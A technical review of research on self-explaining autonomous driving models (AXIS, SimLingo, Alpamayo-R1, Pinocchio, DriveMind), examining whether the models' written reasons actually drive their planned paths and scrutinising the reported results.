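- `what` looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

The simulator runs the command and returns the new movements and the car's scores for things like travel time. The model drafts an explanation, then either chooses another command or stops if it has enough information. It can continue for up to ten rounds, but on average it stopped after about five. It then writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

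The paper illustrates this with the same lane change, in which vehicle 0 is the car and vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction:

| Command | Result | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was moving right | Vehicle 1 was merging into the car's lane |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
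| `remove(1)` | The car stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |

The final explanation is that the car moved left because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation was that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space", nearly the opposite of what happened. The `whatif` command also avoids the problem with CEMA's averages, because it forces the car to stay in its lane in the same scene where the car actually left that lane.

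### What the gains amount to

The test set has 22 questions about ten scenes. In five scenes everyone drives sensibly, in two another driver behaves irrationally, and in three a vehicle is hidden from view. The researchers compared five language models with and without AXIS. A separate model, Claude 3.5, judged all the explanations, rating their correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's description of the scene. It also used each explanation to predict the car's destination and next manoeuvre, choosing each from four options.

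The paper's main claims are that AXIS improved perceived correctness by at least 7.7% and goal prediction by 23% for four of the five models. Both are relative gains, not percentage points. The 7.7% is GPT-4.1's rise from 3.00 to 3.23, but by the paper's own figures, DeepSeek-R1 gained slightly less, about 7%. DeepSeek-V3 gained the most, about 21%. The 23% is the smallest of the four gains in goal prediction. It is also GPT-4.1's, a rise from 59% to 73%, which is 14 percentage points, or three more questions out of 22.

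These scores come from each model's best round, which the researchers chose partly by the correctness rating. A passenger would have no expert description to help choose the best round. An earlier version of the paper (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) also gives scores for each scene across all rounds. The table includes averages of these scores, weighted by the number of questions per scene, and shows the prediction scores as numbers of questions.

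| Model | Correctness alone | AXIS, best round | AXIS, all rounds | Goals right, alone → AXIS | Manoeuvres right, alone → AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

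When scores are averaged over all rounds, Llama's gain nearly disappears and DeepSeek-R1 does slightly worse than it did alone. This is a harsh test, because the average includes drafts the models wrote after a single command. The samples are also small, with standard errors of 0.22 to 0.34 for the correctness averages, so even the gains from the best rounds could partly be noise.

AXIS did not improve goal predictions for DeepSeek-R1, and predictions of the next manoeuvre got worse for three models. With no explanation, the judge got the goal right 56% of the time, more often than with DeepSeek-R1's explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' longer explanations, which list more causes, confused the judge. The judge also preferred GPT-4.1's and Llama's unaided explanations to their AXIS ones, often because the AXIS explanations lacked exact times and distances,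 which people might consider superfluous.

Scenes with irrational drivers or hidden vehicles were the hardest. The models mostly treated everyone as obeying the rules, and never used a command to make a driver behave irrationally. When told that a vehicle might be hidden, they either missed its role or treated every vehicle except the car as hidden. In the one scene that ends in a collision, the judge predicted the next manoeuvre correctly from the explanations GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote unaided, but never from those they wrote with AXIS.

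The judge's standard also contained at least one error. In one scene the car moves right to prepare for a right turn, but the expert description has it moving left, so a correct explanation could lose marks. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that language models are biased judges and call for a study with people.

### Causes in the scene and computation in the car

If the car keeps its lane when vehicle 1 is removed from the simulation, the planner itself has chosen differently, which is direct evidence that the lane change depended on vehicle 1. Neither a surrogate tree nor an attention map can provide this evidence, but getting it requires the simulator to run the real policy. AXIS also allows an approximation, such as a model trained on recorded behaviour, and its explanations would then describe that model.

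The evidence also covers only the changes that someone tries. In the lane-change example, the language model concluded that vehicle 2 had no influence after only looking up what that vehicle was doing. The conclusion may be right, but only `remove(2)` or a similar command would have tested it. AXIS also does not test the claims in its finished explanation, whereas FAX does for the Crafter agents.

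Every replay also depends on how the simulator models other drivers. When a passenger asks CEMA whether turning at the crossroads without giving way could have caused a collision, it answers "A collision would not have occurred", because vehicle 1 had stopped and was turning left. AXIS's test set contains the same scene, except that vehicle 1 abandons the turn, drives straight on and hits the car. CEMA's answer is faithful to the planner, which chose to turn because it predicted that vehicle 1 would wait, but whether the answer is right about the road depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

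Even perfect replays would not show how the policy turned the scene into an action. Two cars might both change lanes when vehicle 1 cuts in and both stay put when it is removed. One predicts that vehicle 1 will slow down and calculates the delay. The other follows a fixed rule of changing lanes whenever something cuts in front of it. "It moved left because vehicle 1 cut in" is true of both, but "it moved left to save time" is true only of the first. A replay in which vehicle 1 cuts in and then speeds away could distinguish them, since only the second car would still change lanes. But for any set of replays, there are policies that behave the same in all of them and work differently inside.

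This matters less for IGP2, because anyone can check in its code that the planner uses an explicit score for travel time. A neural network trained to drive may have no such score. AXIS could still find which vehicles the network responds to, but any account of the network's goals would be the language model's interpretation. Gyevnár and colleagues accept this limit. They call AXIS's output "action explanations" and recommend other methods for anyone who wants to know how a policy works internally.

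## SimLingo, a model that comments on its driving in a simulator

AXIS explains a car's planner from the outside, by rerunning it in altered scenes. A driving network can also write its own explanations, and if it writes them before it plans its path, they may affect the plan. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model that works this way, developed at the British self-driving company Wayve and tested only in the CARLA simulator. Wayve had earlier trained LINGO-1 (2023) on real drives in which expert drivers commented on what they were doing, and followed it with LINGO-2 (2024), which combined commentary with driving.

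### Comment first, path second

SimLingo starts from InternVL2-1B, a small general-purpose model for images and text. At each step it receives an image from a front-facing camera, the car's speed, and directions, which are either the next two points on the route or a command such as "turn left". In response to a prompt about what the "ego", meaning the car itself, should do next, SimLingo writes its comment one word at a time. One more pass through the network then produces points one metre apart, which define the path, and points a quarter of a second apart, which define the speed. Two controllers turn these points into steering and acceleration.

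The final pass receives the comment along with the image, speed and directions, so the network could still plan from the image without using the comment.

SimLingo learned to drive by copying PDM-lite, a hand-written program with direct access to data from the CARLA simulator. The recordings contain 3.1 million moments of driving. Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes through difficult situations. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. SimLingo averaged 85.07, against 64.22 for the best earlier model in their comparison. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, have since reached 91.01 with a model built on the same base.

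### Comments that give the expert's reasons

A program wrote SimLingo's training comments by applying rules to the simulator's data and PDM-lite's calculations. Each comment starts with the route, which is "Follow the route" unless the car has to leave its lane, for example to go around a construction site. It then describes what the car does with its speed, such as "Slow down" or "Come to a stop now", and gives the reason. A complete comment might be "Follow the route. Come to a stop now due to the pedestrian crossing in front of you."

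The reason comes from the formula that PDM-lite uses to control its speed, the Intelligent Driver Model. In its standard form, it sets the car's acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed and v₀ the desired speed. The gap to whatever is ahead is s, and s* is the gap the car should keep at its present speed. When s falls below s*, the last term exceeds one and the car brakes. The thing ahead can be a vehicle or a pedestrian, but also a red light or a stop sign. The program looks up which object determined the expert's speed and puts it into the comment, with details such as a vehicle's colour.

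SimLingo's training comments are a much better source of reasons than the annotators' guesses in BDD-X, because they name the object that the expert, PDM-lite, used in its calculation. They are therefore likely to be faithful explanations of PDM-lite's decisions.

But SimLingo has no such formula or list of objects, only an image and what it learned from copying PDM-lite. Suppose PDM-lite often stops for pedestrians in places where other cars are stopping too. SimLingo could learn to brake when it sees brake lights and, separately, to write that it is stopping for a pedestrian. Training penalizes the comment for differing from the expert's comment and the planned points for differing from the expert's driving. No part of the penalty compares the comment with the plan, so the two can agree simply because both imitate the same expert.

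In at least one kind of scene, the training comment gives a reason that SimLingo cannot see. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, the comment is "Give way to the emergency vehicle", but SimLingo has only a front camera and would have to guess from other signs that the vehicle is there. Renz and colleagues did adjust another comment for this limitation. After the car has passed an obstacle, the comment mentions only "the obstacle", because the camera often can no longer show what it was.

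Renz and colleagues tested the commentary on scenes from a CARLA town whose comments they had withheld from training. GPT-4 graded how closely the content of SimLingo's comments matched that of the program's comments. SimLingo scored 78.94, and InternVL2-1B without the extra training scored 14.95. The researchers note that the comparison favours SimLingo because the base model had not trained on images from the simulator. The base model had also never seen the kind of comment it was asked to produce. The score shows that SimLingo usually gives the reason PDM-lite would have had, which is useful for describing the scene accurately, but it can't show whether SimLingo drove for that reason.

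### Driving with and without language

Renz and colleagues also trained versions of SimLingo with fewer language tasks. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the spread between runs. A route counts as a success if the car completes it without an offence.

| Training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 84.67 ± 1.52 | 64.70% ± 3.22 |
| With commentary | 84.55 ± 0.42 | 65.00% ± 0.64 |
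| With commentary and questions about the scene | 84.41 ± 1.38 | 64.85% ± 2.24 |
| With all of these and Action Dreaming | 85.07 ± 0.95 | 67.27% ± 2.11 |

Learning to comment made no visible difference to the driving. The last version, the full SimLingo, did slightly better, but the gain in driving score was smaller than the spread between runs. A much smaller model that the researchers had built earlier, with no language abilities, scored 85.94.

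Renz and colleagues then had the full model plan without writing a comment first. Its driving score was 84.41, compared with 85.07 when it wrote comments, and it succeeded on 64.84% of routes, compared with 67.27%. Neither difference was statistically significant. They suggest that stated reasoning might help if the training data and methods were designed for it.

This is fairly good news for developers, because the commentary doesn't make the driving worse and a car that needs to react faster can skip it. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to treat the comments as the reasons for the driving, because SimLingo evidently drives about as well without them. Still, similar scores don't prove that the comments have no effect. They could change the plan at many moments, improving it at some and worsening it at others, without changing the average score.

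### Several futures for one image

Renz and colleagues note that a driving model's language can be unconnected to its driving. For example, a model might report a red light while planning to speed up. Adding instructions to ordinary recordings would not fix this, because the network can ignore them. If the expert brakes at a red light and the instruction is "slow down", the image alone is enough to predict the braking.

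SimLingo's solution, Action Dreaming, pairs the same image with several instructions, each with a different path. A program starts from a recorded moment, replays the other road users' movements, and uses a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the car would have gone if it had accelerated, braked, aimed for a particular speed, changed lanes or steered towards an object such as a traffic cone. An image of a red light might appear once with an instruction to speed up and once with an instruction to move left. A network that ignored the words would plan the same path both times, so at least one plan would be wrong.

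Some of these futures end on a pavement or in a collision, which does no harm because no car drives them, even in the simulator. A marker in the prompt, the "dreamer flag", determines whether SimLingo should plan for any instruction, safe or not, or refuse unsafe ones.

The success rate on such instructions rose from 28.22% to 72.96%, according to the text of the paper. The baseline is a version trained only on CARLA's own navigation commands. However, the table of results in *SimLingo* gives different figures for both, 24.52% and 81.13%:

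| Instruction | Without Action Dreaming | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 56.45% | 92.45% |
| Slow down | 22.58% | 84.91% |
| Reach a target speed | 19.35% | 86.79% |
| Change lanes | 3.23% | 83.02% |
| Drive towards an object | 20.97% | 58.49% |
| Average | 24.52% | 81.13% |

The table's averages are correct for the rows above them, so an arithmetic error does not explain the mismatch. The baseline's individual percentages fit a test of 62 instructions of each kind, while SimLingo's fit a test of 53, which suggests the two columns come from different samples. The paper does not explain either discrepancy.

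A later test by Wang and colleagues gave results closer to the figures in the text. They ran Action Dreaming on a baseline that appears to be SimLingo, since it has the same driving scores, and it averaged about 72% on the five original kinds of instruction. The improvement is large whichever figures are right.

The test is fairly lenient, though. A lane change counts as successful if the planned path ends closer to where the lane change should end than to where the expert went, so a path that goes just over halfway passes. The test is also open loop, so SimLingo never has to complete the manoeuvre.

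*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SimLingo follows instructions in closed loop. It ran each CARLA scene twice with different requests that were both possible, such as turning left and going straight. A model that always turns left would fail one of the two. SimLingo fully carried out 7.81% of the requests, and both requests in only 2 of 192 pairs (1.04%).

These requests were much harder than those in Action Dreaming. Some involved parking in a particular numbered space or visiting two places in order, so a low score doesn't mean that SimLingo ignores instructions. Under looser criteria, it satisfied both requests in 35.94% of the pairs, more than any other model in the CARLA test. But a high success rate in Action Dreaming doesn't show that a passenger could direct the car by talking to it.

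### Obeying an instruction and acting on a comment

Renz and colleagues argue that a model shows it understands language only if its actions change in response to words. Action Dreaming provides that evidence for instructions given to the model. However, SimLingo writes its own explanations, and a network can respond to instructions while making little use of the explanations it writes.

The training data does little to make SimLingo rely on its comments when it chooses a path. Each image in the commentary data comes with one comment and one path, both from the expert, so the network can usually work out the path without the comment. Action Dreaming was designed to remove this shortcut by giving each image several possible paths and having the instruction determine which one is correct. In a small share of the training examples, the prompt already contained the expert's comment, but the path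 was still always the one the expert had driven.

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) compared how often the released SimLingo model's plans follow explicit instructions and how often they follow its own commentary. The plans followed instructions 94–99.9% of the time. When the researchers forced the commentary to state a different decision, the plan followed that decision only 32% of the time. Removing the commentary changed what the car planned to do in 13.9% of frames. SimLingo's comments therefore influence its driving, but much less than a person's instructions do.

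Even the 32% may be too high, because a plan can match the new decision by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues classified each plan as stopping, slowing, keeping speed or accelerating, and found that the plan contradicted SimLingo's unedited comment in 49.3% of frames. Some of those plans would already have matched a different comment before any edit.

The comments agreed better with what the car went on to do, contradicting its movement in 21.0% of frames. SimLingo makes a new plan at every step, so the car's movement over the next few seconds comes from many plans, and the comment may predict that movement better than the current plan does. Most of the agreement could come from SimLingo having learned both the comments and the driving from PDM-lite, although a passenger who noticed it might reasonably conclude that the car was acting on the comments.

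## Training a driving model to act as it says

SimLingo's training penalized bad comments and bad plans separately and never compared the two. The chip maker NVIDIA added that comparison when training the driving model described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model writes a short reason, then plans a trajectory, and earns a reward during training when the two agree. It learned from 80,000 hours of recorded real drives from 25 countries.

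### Labels that can't cite the future

NVIDIA's researchers first needed examples of good reasons, and they found three common faults in existing datasets. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"). Some cited irrelevant details, such as sunny weather. Others cited events that happened after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. A model that copies explanations of the last kind learns to give reasons based on information it could not have had when it made the decision.

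Their own labels, called "chains of causation", each link one driving decision to its causes. The decision comes from a fixed list, with seven options for speed (such as yielding, or following the vehicle ahead) and eight for steering (such as changing lanes, or nudging sideways within the lane). The causes can be anything relevant in the scene.

Annotators work from a chosen moment, usually half a second before the car changes what it is doing. They first see only the two seconds before that moment and list the objects and signals that might matter. They then see the next six seconds, pick the decision the car took, and write the explanation, using only causes from their first list, plus the route and traffic rules. They have to prefer the immediate cause. For example, if the car is second in line at a red light, they give the car in front as the reason for stopping, rather than the light.

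The dataset covers 700,000 video segments. People wrote or verified roughly a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest by a similar procedure, with the car's recorded path and speed as extra input. To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The causal links in the structured labels scored more than twice as high as those in free-form explanations. GPT-5 had written some of the labels it was evaluating, but its answers agreed with human evaluators' 92% of the time.

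This procedure prevents annotators from citing later events to explain an action, but they can still guess wrongly why the driver acted. SimLingo's labelling program could look up which object had determined its expert's speed. Recordings of real drives don't include that information, so these labels are still an observer's explanations, like those in BDD-X, though produced under much stricter rules.

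### How the path decoder reads the sentence

Alpamayo-R1 consists of two networks. The larger one, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the reason. The smaller one, the "action expert", plans the trajectory. It receives the numbers that the larger network stored while processing the images, the motion and the reason, rather than the reason as text.

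The action expert starts from random values for the car's acceleration and curvature (how sharply it turns) at 64 future moments, a tenth of a second apart. It then improves the whole list in five or ten small steps. At each step it computes

a ← a + δ · v(a, o, z)

where a is the list of values, o the observation, z the sentence and δ the size of the step. The network's output v gives the direction in which to change the list. This technique, flow matching, is much faster than writing out the path one number at a time.

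The formula contains o as well as z, so the expert, like SimLingo, can plan from the images and make little use of the sentence.

Writing the reason also slows the model down. In NVIDIA's timing test, it took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed to go from images to path.

### Three rewards

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy both the labels and the recorded paths, but not to make the text it wrote match the path it planned. At one stop sign, the model wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but in the path it planned, the car stopped halfway and did not move again.

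NVIDIA's researchers addressed this with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for the same scene, a reward scores each one, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning quality:** a large language model compares the text with the label and the camera image, and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency:** a program converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and works out from the text what the car is supposed to do. It gives 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
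- **Path quality:** the model loses reward for straying from the recorded path, colliding with something, or moving jerkily.

The researchers added these one at a time to a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model and tested it on recorded drives.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
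| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + consistency reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + path-quality reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows what happened when the researchers rewarded only good reasoning. The text improved a great deal, but it matched the model's own driving less often than before. The grader compares the text with a label about the recorded driver, so the model probably learned to give that driver's reasons while its own path stayed about as good. Anyone who read only the explanations would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved.

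The consistency reward reversed this, and ADE fell as well. One likely explanation is that the first reward keeps the text close to what the recorded driver did, so a path that follows the text ends up closer to the recorded path. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind in recorded drives through roadworks. Fine-tuning on similar labels cut ADE by 9.0%. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded only agreement between the steering manoeuvre the model named and the path it planned. ADE fell by a further 3.0%, although the reward did not use the recorded path.

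The consistency score of 0.85, however, measures the same kind of agreement the model was trained on, and the rule covers only the manoeuvre. "Slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the red light" both match a path on which the car slows, so the stated reason has no effect on this reward. Only the reasoning grade covers the reason, and it measures resemblance to a label.

The model can earn the consistency reward by planning a path that follows from its words. It can also earn it by getting better at predicting, from the images, which path it is about to plan, and writing that down. The reward is the same in both cases, but the words affect the driving only in the first.

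The consistency reward didn't make the small model safer either. Close encounters with other road users rose slightly when the researchers added it, from 5.8% to 6.2%, and fell clearly only with the path-quality reward, which penalizes collisions directly.

### What the reasoning gained, and which versions had the rewards

To find out whether reasoning improves driving, the researchers also fine-tuned versions of the small model to produce different outputs. They scored each version on the best of six planned paths, which is more lenient than scoring a single one. In difficult recorded scenes, the average error was 0.994 metres for a model that only planned paths, 0.928 for one that first named its manoeuvres, and 0.868 for one that wrote full reasons. About half of the improvement therefore came from naming the manoeuvres without giving reasons. In ordinary scenes the error fell less, from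 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

Both versions of the *Alpamayo-R1* paper report a 35% improvement over a model without reasoning in closed-loop tests, but they differ on what improved. In the first version, the car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenes, down from 17%, while close encounters barely changed. The later version's abstract reports the 35% as a reduction in close encounters, and *Training Cars to Reason*, a news summary, gives the same 17% and 11% figures for close encounters. Either way, the difference is about four or five scenes. The simulator, AlpaSim, reconstructs scenes from real recordings, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. NVIDIA also tested the model in a real car, which drove through city streets without human intervention, but the paper doesn't give the distance or number of trips.

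The published weights differ from the model in the table of rewards. In December 2025 NVIDIA released a version with ten billion parameters, which it soon renamed Alpamayo 1. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the page that accompanies its code, this version had no reinforcement learning, so researchers who test the public R1 weights are testing a model that never received the consistency reward. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, did have reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), and is the better subject for studying what such training achieves. The explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 are brief, and NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) gives the example "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones."

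NVIDIA has since released larger and smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA says its action expert converts the larger network's "internal representation" into a path. This description again doesn't specify how much the words contribute. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model small enough to run in a car. The model writes a reason only when needed, so in routine driving there is often no stated reason to check. NVIDIA trained it with rewards from AlpaJudge, a reasoning grader that the company calibrated against human judgments. In December NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation.

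Alpamayo is no longer clearly ahead in its own simulator, AlpaSim. The car maker Xiaomi reports in *DriveFoundry* (2026) that its nine-billion-parameter model beat Alpamayo 1.5 on every AlpaSim measure. Xiaomi's model also had fewer close encounters than Alpamayo 2 Super and left the road less often, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a policy with only 68 million parameters that scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

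### When agreeing with the action is not enough

Foutter and colleagues think that rewarding a model when its text and actions agree is not enough. One of them, Marco Pavone, also works at NVIDIA.

Foutter and colleagues first used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning text had changed and whether it fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which checkpoint planned the more accurate path. If better driving came from better reasoning, the paths and the text should have improved together. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the text had improved, but the paths often got better when the text had stayed the same, and sometimes when it had got worse. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which is fair because the 200 scenes were divided into several small groups.

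Their main argument doesn't depend on that sample. Suppose a car slows and gives as its reason a cyclist who isn't there. Text and action agree, so the sentence passes NVIDIA's consistency rule, but the explanation is false. Their five consistency checks are meant to catch such cases by covering every step from the image to the path. Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, then 24 future positions covering six seconds. The five checks would catch errors like these:

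| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Description fits image | It mentions a cyclist, but the road is empty |
| Justification fits description | The description has a clear road, but the car must slow for a cyclist |
| Manoeuvre fits justification | The justification is about giving way, but the manoeuvre is "pass" |
| Path fits manoeuvre | The manoeuvre is "stop", but the path continues at a steady speed |
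| Path fits justification | The justification is about slowing down, but the car speeds up |

The last check is useful because a manoeuvre can be vague. A car can speed up while following the vehicle ahead, so its path could fit the manoeuvre "follow lead vehicle" but contradict a justification about slowing down.

### Pinocchio, a critic that scores each step

Training requires millions of such judgments, so Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, to make them. It is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates the probability that a check passes.

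Pinocchio learned from 40,000 examples, in four equal groups. One group had explanations written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another had the planner's own output. In the third, the researchers replaced one part of each example with the same part from a different scene. In the fourth, Gemini inserted a single subtle contradiction. Gemini then labelled every example as consistent or inconsistent on each check. Four people labelled 100 examples for comparison, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87–95% of them, depending on the check. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Its accuracy was lowest on the first two checks, at 81% and 78%.

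The second check is defined as testing whether the justification follows from the description, but Gemini was instructed to ignore the description and compare the justification with the camera image. In about a third of the examples that Gemini had altered, it had rewritten the description so that the justification no longer followed from it. A judge that ignores the description can't detect that contradiction, though it may notice under the first check that the description no longer fits the image. The published scores for this step therefore measure whether the justification is true of the scene rather than whether it follows from the planner's description.

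The critic's estimates go into the training objective alongside the path error. The planner learns to maximize the expected value of

−ADE(a, a*) + Σ λₖ log cₖ

where a is the planned path, a* the recorded one, cₖ Pinocchio's probability that check k passes, and λₖ the weight of that check. In the experiments all the weights were equal, and the planner also earned a small reward for keeping to the required format.

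The logarithm heavily penalises a single bad step. If Pinocchio gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, they contribute 5 · ln 0.9, or about −0.5. If one drops to 0.05, the sum becomes −3.4. That contradiction carries the same penalty as an extra 2.9 metres of average path error, so the planner can't make up for it by doing slightly better on the other four checks.

### Results on German roads

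The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 recorded scenes from the United States and tested it in open loop on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, starting each time from the same fine-tuned planner. One was path error alone. Another was a judge that used NVIDIA's grading instructions to compare the planner's output with a reference. A third, the "swap" reward, was high if the planner's path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. They used Gemini to judge the consistency of the results.

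| Reward | ADE | All five checks | Description fits image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Swap | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Judge | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

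Pinocchio produced the most consistent planner, but that planner's ADE was about 16 centimetres higher than with training on path error alone. Results on new American scenes followed the same pattern. The best planner still failed at least one check in almost two in five scenes.

Its lead over the judge is only 3.9 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the two checks on the path. The judge-trained planner described the scene accurately more often. Pinocchio is weakest at checking text against images, and Foutter and colleagues suggest that the planner trained with it inherited this weakness.

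A lead of only 3.9 points is hard to interpret because Gemini had so many roles. It wrote the explanations from which the planner first learned, labelled Pinocchio's training data, and judged the final results. Pinocchio is in effect a small imitation of Gemini, so training a planner against Pinocchio also trains it to satisfy the final judge. The rival judge was Qwen3-VL, Pinocchio's base model, without any training on Gemini's consistency labels. Some of the lead may therefore come from a closer match to Gemini's judgments rather than from better reasoning. The comparison with human annotators helps less than it might because it came before this training, and a planner trained against a critic is likely to find the cases where the critic is wrong. Human ratings of the finished planners would settle the matter. The 18-point lead over training on path error alone is much harder to attribute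 to Gemini's influence, since the Qwen3-VL judge produced most of the same improvement without having trained on Gemini's labels.

The swap reward is the only reward in the table that compares the planner's path under different reasoning, so it comes closest to rewarding words that influence the action. Yet its score is almost the same as for path error alone. The reward may not have worked, or it may have made the path depend more on the words without the consistency checks detecting it. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't prove that the path depends on the text. A planner whose words do influence its path can also fail the checks, for example by describing the scene wrongly and then acting on that description. Editing the text and seeing which planners' paths changed accordingly would show whose words mattered most, but Foutter and colleagues did not run that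 test on the finished planners.

### Sixty-six inserted hazards

In one test, Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist, to the front camera image in 66 of the German scenes. Each model planned once from the original image and once from the altered one. Gemini then scored whether the text identified the hazard and gave a sensible intention, whether the path changed in a sensible direction, and whether the text, path and hazard were consistent. Only full marks counted as a success.

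The paper gives percentages, but counts are more informative with so few scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's percentages are consistent with a total of 65 scenes, so one result is probably missing.

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Everything fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio reward | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Judge reward | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Path-error reward | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
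| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column, five scenes against three, as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. A difference of two scenes could easily be luck, and it can't support the claim in their abstract that training for faithfulness makes a planner more responsive to rare situations.

The path scores differ more, with 21 scenes against Alpamayo's 10. But the planner trained on path error alone responded in 16, so more than half of that advantage did not come from Pinocchio. The test may also have been harder for Alpamayo, which normally uses two seconds of video. The hazard was in only one frame, so the earlier frames would have shown an empty road. Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication, partly because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

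In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained on path error wrote that it should slow down, then planned to go faster than it had without the cyclist. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing, even though its training had rewarded agreement between words and actions. The Pinocchio-trained planner changed its justification and braked.

That planner also made the opposite error, choosing a sensible path when its text was inadequate. Its path was a good response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its text was adequate in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the car reacted sensibly to a hazard that its text omitted or described vaguely or wrongly. Some of these reactions may be chance, since the researchers don't report running the planner twice on the same image to see how much its path varied. The rest would be expected if the planner still based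 much of its path directly on the image, even after training that penalized every detectable mismatch between its path and its text.

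## Driving models that plan as well without their reasoning

The planner trained with Pinocchio still seemed to take much of its path straight from the camera image. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models that could plan without the image too. One used just a few lines of numbers about the car's motion and route, with no images or written reasoning, and scored as well as the model that had all three.

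### A dataset with removable parts

The models learned from DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples that the researchers made from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real drives. They kept the parts of each sample separate, so that they could leave one out and train the model again:

- images from eight cameras, all from the present moment
- the car's current velocity
- its motion history, meaning its positions and velocities over the past three seconds
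- navigation, in the form of a point on the next stretch of road
- the stated reasoning
- the path the recorded driver took over the next three seconds

The full model receives the first four and learns to write the last two.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in DriveMind's training samples. It had nuPlan's annotations of lanes, traffic lights and road users, along with the path the driver went on to take. It had to explain that path as if predicting it, without revealing that it knew the future. The reasons are therefore rationalizations of a known path, whereas NVIDIA's annotators had to list possible causes before they saw what the car did.

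The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, on different versions of the dataset. They tested each fine-tuned model on 14 kinds of scene, with 200 examples of each. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
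| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| No motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| No motion history or current velocity | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| No motion history, current velocity or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

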